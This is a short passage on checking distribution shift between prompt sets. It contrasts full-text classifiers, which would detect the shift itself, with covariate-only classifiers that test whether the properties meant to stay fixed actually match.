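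A classifier given the full text of every prompt would miss few differences between in-distribution and shifted inputs, but like a full-text embedding, it would also detect the shift itself, for example from the names of recent events. A covariate-only classifier should be unable to separate the inputs using only the properties that the researcher meant to hold fixed, and the researcher has to choose those properties.
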